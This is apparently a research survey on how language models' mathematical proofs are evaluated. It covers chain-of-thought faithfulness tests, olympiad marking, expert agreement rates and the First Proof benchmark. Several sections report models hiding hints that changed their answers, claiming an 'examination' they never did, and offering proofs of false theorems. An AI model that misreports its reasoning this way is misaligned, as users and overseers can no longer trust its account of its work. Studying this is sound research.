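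The accuracy of Creswell and Shanahan's own system dropped to 29.5% in that test, mostly because it answered "unknown" to 69.7% of the questions. Hardly any of its answers were therefore wrong. Without the facts, a guess between true and false should be wrong about half the time, so the system was probably still getting some information about the answer. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the rules leak answers to the other systems, and they may leak answers to this one too.

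FaiRR, a system by Sanyal and colleagues, splits the job more finely, into a rule selector, a fact selector and a composer. The rule selector receives the statement to be proved and all the facts and rules. The fact selector receives the statement, the chosen rule and all the facts. The composer receives only the chosen rule and facts, and writes the conclusion. After the last round, a text search looks for the statement or its negation among the conclusions.

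On puzzles like those in its training data, FaiRR got 98.8% of proofs right, and ProofWriter's step-by-step generator got 99.7%. When the people and things in the puzzles had unfamiliar names, FaiRR got 95.9% right and ProofWriter 88.4%. For three-step proofs with these names, the figures were 85.7% and 67.8%. ProofWriter did slightly better when the unfamiliar words were attributes, such as "soft" in place of "blue".

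A small experiment by Sanyal and colleagues suggests why names led ProofWriter to make mistakes. Given "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", it correctly inferred that Chris is quiet. When they added "Steve is blue", it cited the same two sentences but inferred that Dave is quiet, although no Dave appears in the input. The cited premises therefore can't fully account for the conclusion, whereas FaiRR's composer works only from the premises cited.

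Sanyal and colleagues say their design ensures faithfulness. It does ensure that the conclusion comes from the premises shown, but a good deal remains open:

- The selectors see what they are supposed to prove, so they can pick premises to suit an answer they already favour. Creswell and Shanahan's value function sees the question too.
- On ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan's halter reads the question and the final conclusion together when it answers, so the answer there doesn't depend on the chain alone.
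- A conclusion may not follow from its premises. This was the fault in about 20% of the FaiRR errors that Sanyal and colleagues examined. In the rest, the system stopped too early.
- Each component is still a neural network, and the proof doesn't record what happens inside it.

These designs also need a complete list of premises to select from, which a mathematician rarely has. The models that now write mathematical proofs have the theorem in their context throughout, so researchers have to test them in other ways.

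### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

If a model uses its written reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023) based several tests on this idea, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises.

| Change to the reasoning | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
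|---|---|---|
| Cut it short or remove it | The missing steps made a difference | The model can answer without them |
| Insert a mistake | The model relied on the altered step | The model ignored the step, or silently corrected it |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording mattered, not just the meaning | The meaning was enough |
| Replace it with filler | The content made a difference | The model can answer without the content |

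An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that can do without its reasoning may still have used it.

In the 2023 tests, paraphrasing the written steps made little difference to performance, so their phrasing did not seem to contain hidden information that the models used. Smaller models were often more faithful than larger ones, and models were less faithful on easier addition problems. Both results make sense if a model relies on written steps mainly when it can't solve the problem without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work that fits this explanation, including a finding that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

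*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* turns the idea into a definition. Let e₁ be the starting point, e₂ the intermediate result and e₃ the conclusion. The correct rule for the second step is f₂, and f is the rule that goes straight from start to conclusion. A model's own second step, g, may depend on everything written so far:

- stepwise reasoning: g(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for every e₁ and e₂
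- skip-step reasoning: g(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁) for every e₁ and e₂

Suppose the task is to double a number and add one. Starting from 3, both kinds of model write 6 and then 7. If a researcher changes the 6 to 10, the stepwise model writes 11, but the skip-step model still writes 7.

*RFEval* (2026) applies a similar test to large reasoning models by inserting reasoning that points to a different answer. On tasks with one right answer, models were prone to correct the inserted error without saying so. This helps accuracy but makes the text a poor record of how the model reached its answer. Training that rewards correct final answers could make faithfulness worse. Accuracy was neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

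Researchers can also look inside the model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that a simple classifier could predict the answer from the model's internal activity before the reasoning began. Shifting the activity in the direction the classifier had found changed the answer far more than equally large shifts in other directions, which suggests that this early signal helps cause the answer.

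*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measures how committed a model is to its answer at each step. On one logical deduction puzzle, a small DeepSeek model wrote six steps while its measured commitment did not change. But the measure may detect when a model is ready to write the answer rather than when it has solved the problem. On a problem that needed a standard inequality, a Qwen model wrote out the key derivation while its measured commitment was still zero, and the figure jumped to one only at the next step.

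Most of these tests track a short final answer. They are awkward to use on proofs because a proof will usually end with the requested conclusion, whatever its intermediate steps are. A researcher would instead have to change a lemma and see whether the later steps use the changed version.

### Planting a hint or a false theorem

Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the reasoning has left out a real cause of the answer. A mention is less informative, since it shows only that the model reported this one influence.

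In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it least often (39.7% of cases) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). Three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so these rates depend partly on the method used.

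The study closest to proofs, by Cornish and Rogers and cited by Young, used 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, models are most likely to leave a hint unacknowledged when their answer is correct, which is also when the omission would be hardest to notice.

A request for a proof always contains a large hint, because it states the conclusion. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested what happens when that conclusion is false. They altered problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false theorems. One problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still offered proofs of 29% of the false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70%.

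On the proof problems alone, GPT-5 accepted the false version of 21.5% of the problems whose originals it could solve and 47.7% of those whose originals it couldn't. For gpt-oss-120b, the two rates were almost the same. Any proof of a false theorem must contain an error, and the request to prove that theorem probably helped cause it. But these results don't show whether the model wrote a step it could identify as wrong or just made a mistake.

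### Comparing the working with the final write-up

A reasoning model's long working is often hidden from the user, who sees only a shorter write-up. The two are easy to compare, but a match shows only that the write-up is faithful to the working, which may itself be an incomplete account of what the model did. Write-ups normally omit some of the working, so a mismatch matters most when the write-up contradicts the working or relies on something not established in it.

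In Young's experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the answer texts. Young interprets this as models recognising the hint's influence and suppressing it in their answers. Ordinary summarising could account for part of the gap, since few people expect a short answer to list everything that prompted it.

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) gives an idea of how much a write-up normally leaves out. Steps that evaluate earlier work made up 18.8% of the working but 5.4% of the final output, while the share of steps that apply a method rose from 33.9% to 44.9%. The paper describes this as the expected difference between thinking aloud and presenting a solution. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) mentions a more troubling mismatch, in which the final answer doesn't result from the working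 at all, but says this needs further study.

### Illogical shortcuts on Putnam problems

The most detailed evidence from mathematics involves no hints or edits. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult exam for undergraduates. They looked for correct answers that rested on a clearly illogical step which the model never acknowledged. Their procedure had four stages:

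1. They kept 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess, which excluded yes-or-no questions, for example.
2. They discarded responses with wrong answers, because a bad step in those is more likely to be an ordinary mistake.
3. A language model divided each remaining response into steps and marked the ones that the stated argument depends on.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. They covered whether the step led to the answer, whether it was obviously invalid, whether the rest of the argument could stand without it, and whether the model ever retracted it or admitted the flaw. If all eight answers fitted the pattern of a shortcut, a researcher read the response and made the final decision.

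One problem from 2024 asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking mode, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n greater than 1. The answer, n = 1 only, is correct, but the response contains no such examination.

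The table gives the number of correct answers for each model and how many of them contained a confirmed shortcut.

| Model | Correct answers | With a confirmed shortcut | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (thinking) | 172 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (thinking) | 115 | 1 | 0.9 |

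The paper lists 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ. Those figures match 10 out of 115 and 1 out of 41, so the two totals appear to have been swapped. Correcting the totals makes the difference between the Qwen models much larger. The DeepSeek counts are too small to show a reliable difference. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

Arcuschin and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds. When they repeated the automatic stage with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged 34.8% of the correct responses Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave without thinking and 22.8% of those it gave with thinking. The rate was again lower with thinking, but these figures appear not to include the manual check, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

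They also tested whether memorisation or chance could explain the shortcuts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took shortcuts even on 2024 problems, which were released after its training data ended, and this suggests that memorised answers were not the only cause. When it tried the 13 affected problems again, twice each, 17 of the 26 new responses contained a shortcut. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, so a study limited to correct answers misses most shortcuts.

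Claude 3.7 Sonnet could evidently recognise most of its illogical steps, which counts against the third explanation, that the model can't tell when a step is illogical. In a separate conversation, it flagged 17 of the 21 confirmed bad steps in its own responses and only about 7% of the other steps. Arcuschin and colleagues think this suggests that the strongest models are aware of making these errors.

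That doesn't follow, because a model may fail to use an ability while it is writing. Arkoudas and Batzoglou studied nine of the leading models tested on ProofGrid, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took one invalid step from each proof with a logical error and asked the model that wrote it whether the step followed. Each model rejected all of its own invalid steps, which numbered between 58 and 161 per model, and on average rated them easy to judge. In one such step, GPT-5.2 had derived A15 from "A16 or A15". Some of the errors look like simple mix-ups between similar labels. Recognising an error later therefore doesn't show that the model was covering for a guess, because the error may have been an ordinary lapse.

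An invalid step can still accurately record how the model reached its answer. In a 2015 Putnam problem about an infinite sum over triangles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed that 2 + 4 + 8 + … equals −2. This is invalid because the series has no finite sum. But the usual formula for a geometric series gives −2, and using that value here leads to the correct total, 17/21, if one treats the whole calculation as algebra. Claude may have reached its answer exactly as it wrote.

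The "careful examination" is a stronger case because no such examination appears in the response. Claude was not in thinking mode, so it had no separate working where it could have done one. It could conceivably have ruled out the other cases internally, but nothing in the text supports that.

### Whether this matters for a proof

Many mathematicians would reply that a proof isn't meant to describe how it was discovered. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) points out that people often get ideas for proofs in flashes of insight or in dreams. In the system it describes, language models write and check proofs, and a proof assistant verifies a formal version. The system would accept a valid formal proof even if it resulted from a lucky pair of model errors, just as mathematicians accept a valid proof whose idea came from a dream.

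This seems right as far as the theorem is concerned. It also means that a tidy write-up with no false starts is not a sign of deception. Most published mathematics leaves out how the proof was found, and that does not make it unfaithful.

The reply doesn't apply to statements about work the author claims to have done. If a model writes "after careful examination" without having examined the remaining cases, the proof has a gap and a false report of what the model did in the same place. A marker can deal with both by requiring the missing cases, without finding out what happened inside the model.

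Arcuschin and colleagues say that written reasoning is better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A complete proof is an exception because it certifies its theorem, but it gives much less evidence of whether the model would succeed on the next one. Testing the model on a variant is often a more direct way to find out, as Sanyal and colleagues did when they changed the names in ProofWriter's puzzles.

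## Competition proofs marked by experts, and how far experts agree

Graders at mathematical olympiads mark hundreds of unfamiliar proofs every year, so researchers testing language models on real mathematics adopted the olympiads' marking methods as well as their problems. The problems are new each year, so the solutions can't have been in the training text of a model that attempts them as soon as they appear.

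### How an olympiad marks a proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading contest for school pupils. Contestants sit two papers of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is marked out of 7, so a perfect score is 42. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the top half of contestants receive medals, and about 8% receive gold. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) also has six problems worth seven points each.

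The IMO's markers are called coordinators. vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes the process from a coordinator's side:

1. The coordinators assigned to a problem solve it themselves, discuss what other solutions might look like and write a marking scheme, all before they see a single script.
2. The coordinators and the leader of each national team read that team's scripts separately.
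3. They meet to agree on a score. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, and the coordinators try to treat every country alike.

Writing the marking scheme in advance is often the hardest part. For a 2024 problem about a snail avoiding monsters on a grid, the coordinators classified every possible optimal strategy, and most scripts then scored 0, 1 or 7. For a 2025 problem about functions, however, the coordinators spent a long time arguing about a deduction that vEnhance doesn't think any student made, and the scheme didn't cover some actual mistakes, such as a small slip that made the final constant too low.

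This process produces one agreed mark, so it doesn't show how often two coordinators would have given the same mark independently.

### One scheme and one lost point

The first problem of the 2025 USAMO is to prove that, for any fixed k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d for every large enough odd n. For example, if k = 2 and n = 101, the base is 202. Since 101² = 50 × 202 + 101, the digits are 50 and 101.

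Here is one proof. Counting from the right, starting at 0, digit i is r divided by (2n)ⁱ, rounded down, where r is the remainder when nᵏ is divided by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹. For i < k, both nᵏ and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ are multiples of nⁱ⁺¹, so r is too. And r isn't zero, because nᵏ is odd and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ is even. So r is at least nⁱ⁺¹, which makes digit i at least n/2ⁱ, rounded down. Since nᵏ < (2n)ᵏ, there are at most k digits, so i never exceeds k − 1. Any n above 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1) is therefore large enough.

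Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, divided the seven points for this problem as follows.

| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Write a formula for each digit | 1 |
| Rearrange the formula so that the digit is easy to bound (here, by taking the remainder first) | 3 |
| Show that digit i is at least n/2ⁱ, rounded down | 2 |
| Choose a large enough N, having proved that nᵏ has at most k digits | 1 |

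Suppose a solution does everything except count the digits. It ends, "Digit i is at least n/2ⁱ, rounded down, and this exceeds d when n is large." The bound gets weaker as i grows, so the argument works only if i has an upper limit that doesn't depend on n. The missing line, nᵏ < (2n)ᵏ, supplies that limit. Under this scheme, the solution loses the last point and scores 6.

Many mathematicians would fill in that line without noticing it was missing. The marking scheme already requires the writer to include it, so two markers who follow the scheme shouldn't disagree about this omission.

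### The 2025 USAMO

Petrov and colleagues gave the six problems to language models within hours of the problems' release and asked for full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. The USAMO doesn't publish official solutions or marking schemes, so the researchers checked solutions posted on a mathematics forum and used them to write their own. All four markers had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each problem independently, after a practice round on problems from 2024.

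The six models in the first round averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42, or less than 5%. The researchers later added five more models. The table gives average scores for all eleven and lists their scores on the two easiest problems separately.

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 30 |
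| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 25 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 19 |
| Seven other models | 0.5–2.0 | 0–1.5 | 0.9–2.0 | 2–5 |

Gemini's 25% is the most informative of the higher scores because, according to Petrov and colleagues, Gemini was the only one of the top four models available before the problems became public. The other three could have seen solutions in training. The markers also knew more about the later models' scripts, which were not fully anonymous. This could have influenced a few marks but could hardly explain the difference between 7.0 and 0.5 on Problem 1.

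The results separate the top four models from most of the others, but there were too few problems to rank the models within either group. The seven weaker models produced 168 solutions between them, and only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks. Flawed logic was the most common first error. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

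### From 25% to full marks

Four months later, two laboratories announced gold-medal scores on the 2025 IMO. Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. Google DeepMind quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming the score and saying that the graders found the proofs clear and mostly easy to follow. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Google's 2024 entry had scored 28, but it needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages and took two to three days.

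OpenAI also reported 35 points, from an experimental model, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that the company did not enter the competition. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and settled the scores by unanimous agreement, according to Analytics India Magazine. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, said the model worked under the same rules as the contestants, without tools or internet access.

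Some claims of official verification that summer deserve caution. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a coordinator recalls company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. Coordinators made those checks without consulting marking schemes, team leaders and fellow coordinators as they usually would. The coordinator also complains that there were no formal rules for AI participation. The post doesn't name a company, and Dolinar's statement is good evidence that Google's score was official. Google and OpenAI both published their proofs, and a commenter on the post checked both companies' solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected them to get full marks.

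The scores showed that both systems could solve the more accessible problems, but gave little evidence of how they would do on harder ones. The IMO usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), and neither system solved it. vEnhance thought the other five were all surprisingly accessible, and 45 contestants tied on 35 points. Publicly available models were still well behind, scoring below 40% on the same problems in *MathArena* (2025).

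*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that official juries also marked models' proofs in two university competitions late in 2025. The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, in Hungary, did not know that a language model had written some of the solutions. The Putnam's graders knew they were marking AI solutions, but not which model had written each one. They used the same marking schemes as for students. The best Putnam entry combined a DeepSeek model with a harness, which is software that calls a model many times to draft, check and revise a proof. It scored 86%, enough for a place among the top three students.

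The 2026 USAMO took place in March, a year after the first test. MathArena, a public evaluation site run by some of the researchers behind *Proof or Bluff?*, now used models for much of the marking:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. The researchers revised most of the drafts heavily, because some of them rejected even small variations on a valid approach.
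2. Gemini rewrote every proof in a standard format without changing the mathematics.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked every proof. If their marks were close, the lowest one stood. If not, each model saw all three evaluations and marked again, and the lowest of the new marks stood.
4. The researchers reviewed every solution by hand, with the models' explanations to help them.

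After this review, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, losing 8 of the 168 points available over four attempts at the six problems. GPT-5.5, released the following month, scored 98.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 60.7%.

The human review was lighter for the two geometry problems, where many proofs ran to pages of algebra. The researchers assumed that the three model graders had between them found every error in these proofs, and mainly checked that the marks were consistent. The results for a third of the exam therefore depend on models finding the mistakes. The reviewers' totals hardly differed from the models' totals, but the reviewers could see the models' explanations, so their marking was not independent. Even so, lenient marking is unlikely to explain a rise from 25% to 95%, since the procedure always took the lowest mark and people read most of the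 proofs.

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), got a perfect score at the IMO in Shanghai that July. Huawei announced the same result for its own system (ABC Color, *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas*, 2026). According to RedNote, companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, nobody could help the model, and its solutions went to the IMO's organisers for marking (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

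Other people tested systems on the problems privately. An investor, Deedy Das, reported 42 out of 42 for all four systems he tried, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a blind-marked test of eight models in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, scored 30, one point above the cutoff for gold. These tests are weaker evidence than marking by the IMO, but they suggest that gold-level scores no longer required a special system.

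| Competition | System | Score (%) | Who or what marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | Two experts per problem |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 83 | IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | 83 | Three former medallists, outside the competition |
| Putnam 2025 | DeepSeek model with a harness | 86 | The official graders |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95 | Three models, then human review |
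| IMO 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 100 | The IMO's organisers, according to RedNote |

### Right answers and right proofs in the Open Proof Corpus

A competition gives six to twelve problems a year. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,010 problems, mostly from school competitions. It contains 5,062 proofs by six models, which thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds marked over four weeks.

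The judges labelled each proof correct or incorrect, instead of awarding points, and wrote a short justification. Their instructions defined how many small mistakes and omissions a correct proof could contain. They could decline to mark a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, and they could flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, without its verdict. The judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts about as often after this change as before it, so the lists don't seem to have biased them.

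The judges accepted 43% of the proofs. This figure is a poor measure of the models' ability, because the researchers kept adjusting the difficulty of the problems to get roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs.

A smaller part of the corpus uses 112 MathArena problems with definite final answers to test whether a right answer implies a right proof. Judges marked the reasoning only in solutions that reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores for final answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, with 59.5% of o3's answers accompanied by a correct proof.

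These three models scored similarly on final answers but quite differently on proofs. That difference matters more than the average gap. If every model lost the same share of its marks on proofs, a final-answer benchmark would still rank them correctly, and a reader could simply scale the scores down.

Dekoninck and colleagues also measured how much a system gains from several attempts. In one experiment, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then chose one. A single attempt was correct 26% of the time. Choosing by labelling or scoring each proof separately raised this to 36%, and choosing by comparing proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%. A competition score therefore depends on the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them, as well as on the model.

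Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that the researchers examined included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

### How often experts agree

All these scores depend on experts being able to recognise a correct proof. To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges mark about a tenth of the corpus, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Two judges who each accepted 43% of proofs at random would agree on only about 51%.

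The researchers used this figure to estimate p, the probability that a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 5%. The formula treats the judges' mistakes as independent, and they may well not be. A subtle error is likely to escape both judges, and then it counts as agreement. They may also have read the same list of possible problems from o4-mini. The true error rate is therefore probably above 5%.

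Exact agreement is harder to reach on a scale from 0 to 7. Two annotators in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

Studies have found that mathematicians agree less than one might expect when they judge each other's arguments. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. About a quarter accepted it, and the rest rejected it.

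The argument is meant to show that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. It starts from the rule that, when k is not −1, the integral of xᵏ is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) plus a constant. As k approaches −1, xᵏ approaches 1/x and the fraction approaches ln x, from which the result is inferred.

The result is true, but the proof assumes without justification that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. This holds here for positive x but can fail for other functions. Applied mathematicians were more willing than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, yet most who accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

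Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and then interviewed them. How they checked an argument depended partly on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written it. A model is neither, so markers may give it the benefit of the doubt they would give a colleague, or demand every step as they would from a student. The Putnam's graders knew that they were reading AI solutions and the Schweitzer jury did not, but the two competitions set different problems, so we can't tell from their results whether this made a difference.

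Lecturers also disagree when marking student work. Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, asked four professors to mark the same student proofs. They largely agreed on what makes a proof good, but weighed those qualities differently when marking. Miller, Infante and Weber (2018), in *How Mathematicians Assign Points to Student Proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians as they marked, and also found that the same proof could receive quite different scores. Both samples are too small to give a reliable rate of disagreement.

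### Missed errors and missing details

Two markers can disagree because one of them has missed an error. For example, only one might notice that the earlier proof used one letter for two different odd numbers. Once that marker points out the mistake, the disagreement should end. More markers and more time would reduce disagreements of this kind.

Two experts can also disagree about whether an omission they have both noticed counts as a gap. It helps to agree on a rule in advance, such as the one that makes the last point on the USAMO problem depend on counting the digits.

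In the calculus experiment, the judges seem to have disagreed mostly about how much detail the proof needed, since those who accepted it usually stood by it when they saw the objection. In the Open Proof Corpus, a coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors that one judge had overlooked. The researchers had refined the corpus's detailed instructions about acceptable omissions during a trial in which two judges marked about 35% of some 300 proofs. These instructions probably removed many disagreements about detail before the main marking began, but no instructions could do the same for overlooked errors.

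This also helps explain why the two agreement rates are so far apart. Two mathematicians picked at random from the calculus study would have given the same verdict only about 60% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the corpus. The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from one proof with a debatable step and the second is an average over about 500 proofs. The corpus figure can't show that mathematicians share a standard of proof, because the researchers supplied the standard. The calculus study doesn't show that mathematicians are bad at finding mistakes, either.

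Marking errors matter most when scores are very high. If a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time, a model whose proofs are all correct will appear to get about 95% of them right. Double marking and discussion reduce this problem, which is one reason olympiads use them. The scores are also uncertain because there are so few problems. By the formula *Beyond Benchmarks* uses for margins of error, GPT-5.4's score of 95.2% on 24 solutions is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the results can't establish that GPT-5.5, at 98.2%, writes better olympiad proofs. The MathArena researchers say that such small competitions can track the field's progress but can't reliably rank models.

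### What competitions leave untested

Near-perfect olympiad scores don't guarantee that longer proofs will be reliable. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and the USAMO proof above fits in a paragraph. The written proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture is roughly a hundred times as long, and small differences in reliability can grow over a long proof, as in the medical terminology test.

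Whoever sets an olympiad problem already has a solution, which uses methods that a well-trained pupil could know. Correct solutions also tend to resemble one another, as vEnhance saw on both the snail problem and the function problem. This similarity makes a marking scheme possible. For a research problem that needs a new method, a marker has no list of expected steps to work from.

**Knowing that a proof exists.** Olympiad contestants who are asked to prove a statement know that it is true and that somebody has proved it, but researchers have no such guarantee. MathArena tests models without this guarantee in a separate benchmark, BrokenArXiv, by asking them to try to prove 87 false statements. Each statement contradicts a result from the summary of a recent paper. The benchmark resembles *BrokenMath* but takes its material from research.

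Since the statements are false, the language model that grades the responses only has to decide whether each one claims to have a proof. The model being tested gets no points for "proving" the false statement, usually one for changing it without saying so, and normally two for noticing that the statement is false or admitting to having no proof.

| Model | USAMO 2026 (%) | BrokenArXiv (%) |
|---|---|---|
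| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 4.5 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are only three points apart on the USAMO, but GPT-5.5 scores almost twice as much on BrokenArXiv. BrokenArXiv's false statements come from research papers, so they are harder than olympiad problems. But a model can score full marks without solving anything, by saying that it has no proof. The request gave no hint that the statement might be false, and a mathematician who asks for help with a mistaken conjecture won't give one either.

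## Research-level proofs reviewed blind by specialists

First Proof, a project that research mathematicians launched in February 2026, now tests language models much as mathematics journals review papers. Journal referees have no marking scheme. They read the argument an author sends and advise an editor on whether to publish it. First Proof has run three batches of ten problems, all from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had proved the results but not yet published the proofs, so the proofs should not have been in the models' training data.

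### A first batch without referees

For the first batch, the organisers posted the problems online, kept the answers encrypted and gave participants a week to solve them. Anyone could enter and use any system, and nobody checked how much help they gave it. Mathematicians then discussed the proposed solutions on a message board. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, language models together solved at least six of the ten problems.

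That figure combines the results of everyone who took part, so it does not measure any one system. A proof might have come from a model working alone or from a week of prompting by a mathematician, and it was sometimes hard to tell which. Participants ran the tests themselves, so nobody could count the failed attempts they did not share. Nobody formally graded the proofs, and some were almost impossible to check. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the company's own estimate, based on expert feedback, that at least five of its attempts were probably correct. The batch could not show how often any model produces a correct research proof unaided.

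### How the second batch worked

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter procedure:

1. Each contributor supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages and a note on its novelty and difficulty. Another expert refereed the proof.
2. In April, the contributors tried the problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. These models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers eventually chose.
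3. The organisers ran four systems themselves. Each had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help.
4. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June, and two or three of them reviewed each solution.
5. The editors read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

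One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The other three were harnesses from academic teams. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot harness, from UCLA, relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Server errors stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions to review. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

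The referees chose among four verdicts, of which the first two counted as a pass:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but its execution needs significant repair.
- Reject: it isn't clear that anyone could rescue the strategy.

### When a flawed proof can pass

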